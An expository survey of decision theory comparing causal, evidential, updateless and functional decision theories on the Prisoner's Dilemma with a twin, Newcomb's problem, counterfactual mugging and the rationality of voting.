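# Policy-level reasoning about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about voting

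## The Prisoner's Dilemma, the question of voting and the standard decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The usual method is to list the available acts, weight the value of each act's possible results by their probabilities, and choose the act with the highest total. This method has awkward implications in two familiar cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In a large election, a single vote almost never changes who wins, so voting only to affect the result seems to be a waste of time, even though the result is made up entirely of such votes.

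Some researchers think the trouble lies in evaluating acts one at a time, and they have proposed alternatives. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In these theories, an agent chooses a policy (a function from every input it might receive to the act it would then perform), or the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Their proponents hold that such an agent will cooperate in some Prisoner's Dilemmas and will often vote. Assessing this claim requires exact statements of both problems and the answers that the older theories give.

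### The game and the argument for defecting

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. We can use the following payoffs, where the first number in each table entry goes to the player on the left.

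| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure everything the player cares about. If a prisoner sympathizes with the accomplice, the 7 and the 10 already reflect that sympathy, so nobody can count it again as a reason to cooperate.

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 10 and cooperating pays 7. If the other player defects, defecting pays 4 and cooperating pays 1. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player has to know only his own payoffs to reason this way, and can ignore whether the other player is rational or well informed. But the same argument applies to both players, and if both follow it they get 4 each, when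 they would have got 7 each by cooperating.

With these numbers, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, whatever the other player does. Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has this form, but any exchange of goods does if each party values its own goods less than the other party does and could keep them while still receiving the other's.

The game here is one-shot, so the players meet once and neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into steady defection. John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Repetition gives a player ordinary causal reasons to cooperate, because a move in one round can affect moves in later rounds. Without repetition, the dominance argument for defection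 still holds, at least between strangers.

### Playing against a twin

Suppose the two players are exact psychological twins who reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know this. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, so neither choice affects the other. The two standard decision theories disagree about what the players should do in this case.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. For a CDT agent, the probability that the twin cooperates is some number x, and x is the same whichever act the agent is considering, because the act cannot influence it. The expected payoffs are:

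- cooperate: 7x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 6x
- defect: 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x

Defecting yields 3 more than cooperating for every value of x, whether the agent is nearly certain that the twin will cooperate or nearly certain that it will defect. Both twins therefore defect and get 4.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, treating the choice of that act as evidence. An EDT agent therefore replaces the single probability x with two: the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and the same probability given that the agent defects. With an exact twin, these are 1 and 0, so the expected payoff is 7 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, and the agent cooperates.

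Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about which probabilities to use, and learning more about the twin does not resolve the disagreement. The philosopher David Lewis, a causal theorist, would defect however alike the partners were and however certain they were of deciding alike because, as he writes in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted."

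### Newcomb's problem

The title of Lewis's paper refers to a puzzle that Nozick (1969) brought to philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An EDT agent calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so it takes both. Philosophers remain split, with 39.0% of professional philosophers favouring two boxes and 31.2% one in a 2020 survey cited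 in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

Lewis showed that a Prisoner's Dilemma can also be a Newcomb problem. Suppose each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is also a Newcomb problem for each prisoner, because one could predict what a prisoner will do from what a similar person does in the same situation. The two prisoners need not be closely alike. Lewis calculated that, with these sums, the two conceptions of rationality conflict as soon as a prisoner thinks the other's choice will match their own with a probability above 0.5005. This threshold would be higher if the $1,000,000 prize were smaller relative to the $1,000. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways, but dominance and correlation conflict in both.

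EDT earns more in the twin case and in Newcomb's problem, but it has not won the debate, mostly because of cases like the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence of having the lesion, so an EDT agent gives up a harmless pleasure even though abstaining does not prevent the cancer, while a CDT agent smokes. Defenders of EDT have ways to avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that versions of EDT with the standard repairs also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes CDT as the current standard, largely seen as superior to EDT, though its lead appears narrower in the survey figures.

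### Hofstadter's superrationality

The idea that similar reasoners will choose alike, and should take this into account when choosing, reached a wide public before any of the newer decision theories existed. *Metamagical Themas* (1985) reprints columns from *Scientific American* in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described writing to twenty friends. He asked each to send back one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which would serve as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 each and mutual defection paid them $1 each, while a lone defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

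Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for every player, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The players will therefore all choose C and get $57 each, or all choose D and get $19 each. Since each prefers $57, each should choose C. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do the same, and he insisted that the argument does not involve one mind influencing another.

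Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had not reasoned as Hofstadter did; one flipped a coin. Scott Buresh gave the most instructive reply. Buresh noticed an inclination to cooperate about a third of the time, took this to be typical, and so expected six or seven cooperators. With that many cooperators, defecting would pay roughly three times as much as cooperating, so Buresh defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own inclination to predict how the others would choose, but then made his final decision as if that decision were not also evidence of theirs.

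The replies show how people reasoned but don't settle how they should have. Hofstadter's argument also has a gap, because a causal theorist can agree that all rational players choose alike and hold that they all choose D. Hofstadter needs a further step, from "it will be all C or all D" to "so compare the two and do your part in the better one". He was uneasy about this step himself, and remarked that "take your pick" is a misleading way to put it, since nobody picks the answer to a division problem. UDT and FDT are partly attempts to replace this step with an exact rule.

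### Whether to vote

Hofstadter also drew on elections. Two distant counties may return similar results year after year with no contact between them, because similar pressures act on similar people. For the individual deciding whether to turn out, though, the standard calculation leaves such similarities aside. Let p be the probability that the vote is pivotal, meaning that without it the election would have had a different result. Let b be the benefit to the voter of the preferred side's winning, and c the cost of voting in time and trouble. A self-interested voter should vote if

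p × b > c.

The formula goes back to Anthony Downs in 1957. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. This term can make voting rational by giving the act a value that doesn't depend on who wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) covers several motives of that kind, such as expressing loyalty to a side. Without such motives, the case for voting depends on p, which is tiny in a large election.

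The reason is mostly one of counting. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, imagines a voter among a million others, all certain to vote for one of two candidates. The others can give the first candidate any number of votes from 0 to 1,000,000, and only at exactly 500,000 does one more vote matter. If all the counts were equally likely, that would be a chance of about one in a million. A close race makes the middle counts likelier than that and a lopsided race makes them less likely. (Even an exact tie is only half a victory. If a coin would have settled it, the extra vote changes the winner half the time.)

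Some published estimates of the chance of casting a decisive vote are far smaller. The philosopher Jason Brennan gives an example in which 122 million people vote independently, each with a 50.5% chance of choosing the leader. The probability of a decisive vote is then less than one in a number with more than 2,600 digits. Barnett attributes this result to the model, which treats votes as independent tosses of a coin with a known bias. That leaves almost no uncertainty about the final share, whereas real forecasts miss by whole percentage points. From weaker assumptions, he derives a chance of at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens, if the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning. Toby Ord has a similar bound, which Gelman (2024) endorses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* for elections that are not foregone conclusions. Presidential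 voting in California is a foregone conclusion, and the chance of a tie there is much lower.

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) gives the best-known estimate for an actual election. Using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election, it estimates that one vote had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result on average, and about a 1 in 10 million chance in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Even in those four states, a voter who values the time spent at $10 would need to gain more than $100 million personally from the preferred result for voting to be worthwhile. Barnett accepts that voting is "hardly ever" rational for people who are wholly self-interested.

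Barnett's own defence of voting applies to people who care about everyone. The total benefit of a better government grows with the population about as fast as p shrinks, so for a public-spirited voter the product can exceed the effort of voting. This argument is entirely causal and doesn't need UDT or FDT. Reasoning about the cohort of like-minded voters in Yudkowsky's *'Rationality' of voting in elections* matters most for voters who count only a private benefit, because Barnett's defence doesn't cover them.

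### How far the two problems match

For the supporters of one candidate, the position resembles the prisoners'. Each of them gains b if their side wins, each saves c by staying at home, and if b is larger than c they would all rather turn out and win than all stay in and lose. The payoffs to a single supporter, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma, depend on how many of the others vote:

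| | Too few others vote | Others are exactly one short | Enough others vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporter votes** | −c | b − c | b − c |
| **Supporter stays home** | 0 | 0 | b |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no case like the middle column, since cooperating is worse for the cooperator whatever the other player does. Because voting is better in the middle column, staying at home does not dominate, and a CDT agent abstains only because that case is so improbable. Suppose all 25 members of a club want a motion passed, and it needs 13 votes. A member who expects exactly twelve others to show up then has a causal reason to go.

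The threshold also means that the club does not do best when everyone votes. The thirteenth vote produces the entire benefit, and each of the remaining twelve only lowers the members' combined payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, by contrast, each additional cooperator raises the players' combined payoff by 3.

In Yudkowsky's example, Kodos beats Kang in a regional election by 50,833 votes to 50,220. One more vote for Kang would have changed nothing, but 614 more would have changed the winner. Kang's supporters might therefore think of themselves as deciding together, and Kodos's supporters, who have the same numbers, might do the same. If this reasoning brings out 614 more voters on each side, Kodos still wins by 613, and another 1,228 people have spent time and effort on voting.

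## Choosing a policy instead of an act

When twins treat their two choices as one, or Kang's supporters think of themselves as deciding together, they assume that other people's acts will vary with their own. Hofstadter gave no exact rule for when an agent may assume this. Wei Dai proposed one in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. The rule changes what the agent sees itself as choosing.

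### Dai's first algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string of bits recording all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

The most immediate consequences are computational. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X gets Y back, wherever that program runs, and continues from there. Less directly, if a program instead calls S′, a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as S, then settling the output of S also settles the output of S′. Looser links also count, for instance if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. These are all cases of logical dependence, in which two outputs vary together because they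 come from the same or related computations.

To apply this to the physical world, Dai represents each possible world as a program that calls S. An agent that does not know which world it is in has a list of these programs, P1, P2 and so on. Running a program produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens in that world. The agent's utility function assigns a value to each list of histories, with one history per program.

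The agent usually can't be certain which histories would follow from a given output, because working that out may take more mathematics than it can do. Dai fills this gap by assuming a component called a "mathematical intuition", which supplies probabilities. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the procedure out in exact notation. Let E be a list of histories, U(E) its utility, and M(X, Y, E) the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of returning Y is

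EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

and the algorithm returns the Y for which this sum is greatest. Dai's later work led people to call this version UDT1.

UDT1 is closer to a template than to a finished theory, because its formula gives a definite answer only after somebody has supplied the world-programs, the utilities and M. The formula does not mention causes or evidence, so M has to represent everything the agent believes about what depends on its output. McAllister notes that the formalism does not even specify how much access M has to the world-programs' code. Dai listed two open problems, how to reason under mathematical uncertainty and how to translate ordinary preferences into preferences about programs, and called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder.

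### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a problem that *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

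Dai wrote the problem as a short program. In outline, it runs as follows:

```
world(coin):
    balance starts at 100
    heads: if S(heads) is "pay", subtract 100
    tails: if Omega's forecast of S(heads) is "pay", add 10,000
```

The agent's utility is its final balance, averaged over the two ways the coin can land. The output S(heads) matters in both. On heads the program calls S directly, and on tails it calls Omega's forecast of what S would return. Let a be the probability, according to M, that Omega forecasts payment if S in fact pays on heads, and let b be the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses. The two outputs are then worth:

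- pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a
- refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

Paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. If Omega is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $5,000 and refusing is worth $150. Paying is still better at any accuracy above 50.5%.

An ordinary Bayesian agent that saw heads would first update, giving tails a probability of 0. It would then compare a balance of $0 with a balance of $100 and keep its money. UDT1 does not update. If a world-program never calls S on the present input and does not depend logically on the result, it adds the same amount to the value of every output, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison. The tails run depends on S(heads), so the agent includes it.

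Dai's second example shows that the agent still uses its observations. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores each prediction, giving a higher score the more probability the agent assigned to the colour drawn. Each sequence of colours drawn so far is the input to a separate call to S, and the output of that call affects the score only in drawing orders that begin with that sequence. To get the best average score over all orders, S has to return the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A UDT1 agent's observations determine which call it is answering, and in problems like this one the result is the same as Bayesian updating.

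*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a LessWrong post by AlephNeil, states the idea more briefly: an agent should choose the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities it had before observing anything. One example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to being left in the desert, 10 to being rescued, and −1 to paying. Once in town, the traveller gets 10 by keeping the money and 9 by paying. But over the whole problem, the strategy of paying is worth 9 and the strategy of not paying is worth 0, because the driver leaves non-payers behind.

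### Whether an agent should decline to update

The main argument for not updating is that it keeps an agent consistent over time. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay Omega once they have seen the coin, although both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. Such agents have reason to bind themselves against their own later judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares find this inelegant and expensive, and argue that a good theory should recommend the act one would have wanted to commit to.

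Extortion shows the advantage of choosing a policy in a case where the agent doesn't have to give anything away. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can predict a trading program's behaviour and has built a virus that would crash the market. Once the researcher releases the virus, the program can pay $100 million to stop it or lose at least $150 million. A CDT program pays. But the researcher releases the virus only when sure of being paid, so a program with a policy of refusing never faces the choice.

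*Embedded Agency* gives an example that doesn't involve an extraordinary predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice pays p² dollars. Never showing the card costs her 25 cents on average. Always showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, because Bob then knows that a hidden card is high and Alice pays a full dollar for it. Alice therefore does better by hiding low cards, even though showing one she has already drawn would bring p down to 0 and save her money. She decides to hide a low card by considering how the same policy would have worked out if she had drawn a high one.

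The objection is most intuitive in counterfactual mugging, where the coin has landed heads and paying $100 gains nothing in the only world there is. Dai's formalism settles this by how it defines the agent. The utility function covers both the heads run and the tails run and must be written before any input arrives, so it cannot express a concern for whichever world the agent turns out to be in. AlephNeil links UDT to the view that every outcome of a random event really occurs, in parallel universes, which would make the tails run as real as the heads run. A person who rejects that view can still decline to update, but needs another reason to care about the outcome that did not happen, such as the value of being an agent that keeps to good policies.

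### The fault Dai found in 2010

UDT1 picks the best output for the input it has received. Dai had taken it for granted that outputs chosen in this way, one input at a time, would add up to the best overall mapping from inputs to outputs. In 2010 Dai found an apparent counterexample. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, one the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must return A or B. If their outputs differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. The copies have the same code, and both want the total to be as large as possible. There are four possible histories:

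| History | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | $0 |
| F | A | B | $20 |
| G | B | A | $20 |
| H | B | B | $0 |

The copy that receives the number 1 faces a tie if its mathematical intuition gives the other copy an even chance of returning A or B, because each of its own outputs is then worth $10. The other copy faces the same tie. If their shared code breaks ties alphabetically, both return A and get nothing. The result is the same if its mathematical intuition predicts that the other copy will match whatever this one does, because both outputs are then worth $0 and the tie-breaking rule again gives A twice. Noticing that they run the same code is enough to make the two copies act alike, but here they need to act differently.

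McAllister, who supplied the notation, argued in discussion on LessWrong that UDT1 could solve this game after all. Nothing in the definition of UDT1 rules out a mathematical intuition with these values:

- M(1, A, F) = 1 and M(1, B, H) = 1
- M(2, A, E) = 1 and M(2, B, F) = 1

The copy with input 1 then expects $20 from A and $0 from B, so it returns A. The copy with input 2 expects $0 from A and $20 from B, so it returns B. They collect the $20, and each copy's expectation is correct.

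Nesov objected that McAllister had found this M by working backwards from the right answer. One could use the same method to build a UDT1 agent that makes the worst possible choice in any problem. McAllister replied with three conditions on M, none of which mentioned which outputs win. For each output, M had to assign probability 1 to a single history. The agent had to receive the utility it expected from the output it actually returned. And M's forecast for the other output had to match what would happen if someone changed this copy's output and left the other copy's as it was. Going through the cases leaves two possible functions, and the copies collect the money under both, returning A and B under one and B and A under the other.

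Nesov was not satisfied, because nothing in the game favours either outcome. If M is a general method of reasoning about programs, as Dai intended, it should assign some probability to each, and a designer who picks one is fitting M to the game. McAllister suggested choosing between them by a fixed convention, such as alphabetical order, and did not expect the conditions to carry over to every game. The exchange shows that some UDT1 agents succeed. But UDT1 gives no reason to expect an agent to succeed if its mathematical intuition was not built with this game in mind, and Dai wanted a procedure that would succeed reliably.

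### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, changes what the agent compares. Let f be a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which is to say a policy. The mathematical intuition now gives M(f, E), the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements f. The agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

for every f it might implement, finds the best one, f*, and returns f*(X). The input plays no part until that last step, when the agent looks up what f* assigns to it.

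In the two-input game, the four mappings are worth $0, $20, $20 and $0. The two $20 mappings still tie, but the tie no longer does any harm because both copies carry out the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. They therefore choose the same mapping, perhaps "A on 1, B on 2", and then look up different entries in it.

UDT1 can also fail when there are no ties. In an example from the LessWrong entry, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats that other choice as independent of its present one and assigns probability s to its being $10. Choosing $10 is then worth 10s and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − s), so the agent chooses $10 if s is above 2/3. It does the same whichever way the coin lands, which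 confirms its expectation. The agent is in a poor equilibrium, where changing only one of the two choices would leave it with nothing. A UDT1.1 agent compares "always $10" with "always $20" directly and takes the $20.

Choosing a policy requires a much larger search than choosing an act. Suppose an agent makes a yes-or-no choice after ten yes-or-no observations. A UDT1 agent compares two outputs, while a UDT1.1 agent compares every mapping from the 1,024 possible inputs to outputs. There are 2^1,024 such mappings, a number with 309 digits, and the agent's mathematical intuition has to assign probabilities to the consequences of each one. No computer could search them all. UDT1.1 defines which choice is best but doesn't specify how a real agent could find it.

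### The formula for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares express FDT through causal graphs, in which variables are nodes and arrows run from causes to effects. They borrow an operation called *do* from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else as it was. CDT and FDT can then be written side by side:

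- CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a 𝔼(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a 𝔼(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed and V is the value of the outcome. "argmax_a" picks out the act a that maximizes the quantity after it. FDT's graph has extra nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions, including one for the output of the agent's own decision function, given exactly these inputs. To evaluate an act, the agent sets that node to the act and recalculates whatever depends on it, which may include its own behaviour, a predictor's forecast or another agent's behaviour. FDT can appear on both sides of its formula because the agent needs only a node for the output and does not have to know its value in advance.

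FDT also drops the condition OBS = x. A CDT agent updates on its observation, whereas an FDT agent changes which node it sets, since its decision function has a separate output for each observation.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees that it is full, and would take both boxes if it were empty. If the function's output for "full" is to take one box, there is a 99% chance that the agent gets $1,000,000 and a 1% chance that it finds the box empty and gets $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If the output is to take both, there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000. So the agent takes one box and leaves behind $1,000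 that it can plainly see. Had it updated on the full box, it would have compared $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and taken both. (Yudkowsky and Soares do print the condition OBS = full in this example, but their arithmetic leaves it out, as their formula requires.)

The results depend heavily on which arrows are in the graph. For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the decision function's output to the prediction. For the smoking lesion, they draw none from the output to cancer, because a lesion does not model the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent smokes. Both judgements are plausible, but they have to be made before the formula can be applied. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a method for working out such arrows from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. FDT also faces a logical difficulty, because a function has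 only one output for a given input, so supposing that it had another means supposing a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. The objection is fair and also applies to Dai's undefined mathematical intuition.

As printed, FDT's formula chooses one act for one observation, so its closest relative is UDT1, and it needs the same kind of help with the two-input game. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses among policies, as UDT1.1 does, though the difference does not affect any problem in their paper. That version and UDT1.1 still differ in how they work out what would follow from a choice. FDT alters a graph, while UDT1.1 uses M, which could draw on any sort of reasoning about programs, including a search for proofs. Soares, quoted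 in the LessWrong entry, reports that Dai does not endorse the graphs and hopes for something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its own output using probabilities for logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential version of FDT, but nobody has yet defined the conditional probabilities it would need for false mathematical statements.

### What each example needs

UDT1.1 and the policy version of FDT do not update on observations, choose a whole mapping from observations to acts, and treat similar computations as varying together. An agent could do any of these things without the others, though discussions often use "updateless" for all three. Soares and Fallenstein already presented policy selection and reasoning about logical dependence as two separate insights. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli,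 2023) formalizes the separation. It adds a node for the agent's decision rule, which determines its act for each observation, and describes FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent sets the rule without conditioning on its observations, and the graph includes logical as well as physical dependence.

An agent can choose a policy instead of an act while still reading the causal graph physically. MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless causal agent of this kind takes one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because the prediction physically depends on the agent's decision rule. The same agent still defects against a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing its own rule does not change the twin's, because on a physical reading the two rules are linked only through the source code they both came from. The agent would cooperate only if the graph had an arrow from its rule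 to the twin's, and only a logical reading includes that arrow.

The result for Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent can treat itself as setting its rule before the predictor acts. The LessWrong entry shows that this timing matters, using a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of it. Before the copy is made, a CDT agent will agree to commit to paying. If asked after the copying but before the coin is revealed, it will refuse, even though it has seen nothing to update on, because its decision can no longer affect the copy. Declining to update is therefore not enough to make an agent pay if it takes itself to be choosing at that later moment. It must also regard the copy's output as varying with its own. The table uses this later point of view throughout.

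| Problem | Decline to update? | Choose a whole mapping? | Treat which computation as varying with one's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | No | No | The twin's |
| Newcomb's problem | No | No | The predictor's |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Yes | No | The predictor's |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes | No | Omega's |
| Two-input game | No | Yes | The other copy's |
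| $10 or $20 after a coin toss | No | Yes | The simulation's |

The last two rows have "no" for updating even though both problems give the agent information. In the two-input game, a copy learns from its number only which copy it is. Both copies exist in the same world, so the number doesn't rule out any world. In the coin game, an agent that has seen heads can ignore the tails world and still do well. Its payment on heads depends on what it would have said on tails, so "always $20" gives $20 even when the heads world is considered alone.

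The twin's case is simpler than either because choosing a mapping amounts to choosing an act. Neither player observes anything that rules out a world the agent should still consider, and both receive the same input. The only question is whether the twin's output stays the same when the agent imagines changing its own. Soares and Fallenstein hold that it must change too, because the two agents are identical and one cannot cooperate while the other defects. A causal theorist can reject that claim, accept everything Dai says about policies and observations, and still defect. EDT gives the opposite answer on both points, so an EDT agent cooperates with its twin but keeps its $100 once it has seen the coin.

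## Cooperating with a copy and with someone merely similar

Dai's method gives the question about the twin's output a precise form. Let S be the algorithm that both players run, and let "problem" stand for everything they know about their situation, including the payoffs (7 each for cooperating, 4 each for defecting, and 10 against 1 if only one defects). The world-program is short:

```
world():
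    my_move   = S(problem)
    twin_move = S(problem)
    utility   = my payoff from (my_move, twin_move)
```

UDT1 works out what follows from each output that S might return:

1. Suppose S returns "cooperate" on this input. Then my_move is "cooperate".
2. The next line calls the same function on the same input, so twin_move is also "cooperate", and the utility is 7.
3. Suppose instead that S returns "defect". Then both moves are "defect", and the utility is 4.
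4. Since 7 exceeds 4, S returns "cooperate".

The payoffs of 10 and 1 are irrelevant because no choice of S makes this program produce them. A source of random numbers would not help either. If each copy cooperates with probability m, independently of the other, its own cooperation lowers its expected payoff by 3m and its twin's raises it by 6m. Its expected payoff is therefore 4 + 3m, which is highest when m is 1.

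The argument has three premises: both players compute the same function on the same input; supposing that the function has a different output means supposing that both players act differently; and 7 is better than 4. Nobody disputes the third, and two machines running the same deterministic program can satisfy the first, though two people never quite do. The disagreement is about what a player should suppose when deciding how to act.

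### Whether the twin's move is fixed

A causal theorist would write the program differently:

```
world():
    my_move   = S(problem)
    twin_move = t
    utility   = my payoff from (my_move, twin_move)
```

Here t is whatever the twin actually does. Defecting now yields 3 more for either value of t, so S returns "defect", and the reasoning is as valid as before. Both programs fit the physical facts, which are two rooms, two identical machines and no signal between them. They also give the same outcome for the output that S actually returns, and differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else. The four steps above derive cooperation, but they start from a program that already specifies what would have happened in that case.

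The causal theorist argues for the second program on the grounds that nothing the player does can affect the twin's move, which may already have happened. Schwarz takes this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discussing a version in which the twins serve one year each in prison if both stay silent and five each if both confess. Schwarz considers confessing rational and accepts that irrational twins would get out sooner.

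One difficulty with this reply is that the player's own move is fixed in the same sense. If S is deterministic, its output on this input was settled when somebody wrote the code, and deliberating is only the process of computing it. If the player can still treat its own output as open, it needs a reason to treat the twin's identical output as fixed. The causal theorist's reason is that the player's deliberation causes its own move but not the twin's. But that reason depends on causation, so the fact that the twin's move is already settled adds nothing to the argument.

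Yudkowsky and Soares think a causal theorist in Newcomb's problem changes the agent's act while leaving its decision function alone. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator, adding 6,288 and 1,048, displays 3,159 while the sum of the two numbers remains 7,336. If one instead holds fixed that the agent and the predictor agree, taking one box is the dominant act. Cooperating is likewise dominant for the twins if one holds fixed that they act alike. Each way of imagining alternatives has its own dominance principle, so we can't use dominance to decide which way is right.

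The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised another problem case for CDT, which Levinstein and Soares describe in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities an agent will choose to be in tomorrow, and will be waiting there. The agent values survival at $1,000. For $1 it can buy a truly random coin and use it to choose the city, which gives it an even chance of escaping. A CDT agent assigns fixed probabilities to Death's location. Whatever these are, at least one city looks worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth only $499, so the agent keeps its dollar and dies. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, but the standard ones do not. An EDT agent does buy it, so the example counts against ignoring a known connection between choice and prediction, but it doesn't show that FDT describes that connection correctly.

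### Schwarz's objections to the supposition

FDT describes the connection by supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as that S defects when in fact it cooperates. One objection is that nobody has explained how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. Schwarz also raises some specific worries.

One objection comes from proof by contradiction. Mathematicians who assume that there is a largest prime accept everything they can derive from the assumption, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that S defects implies both that the twin defects and that the twin cooperates. Another objection is that the resulting probabilities would not be coherent. An agent that supposes a false output presumably remains certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, but those rules entail that the supposition is false, so the agent is certain of some premises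 and not of what follows from them. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce also covers FDT. The theorem assumes coherence and derives expected utility maximization from conditions on an agent's preferences.

Schwarz also asks whether S would have different outputs in other decision problems if it had a different output here. If so, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

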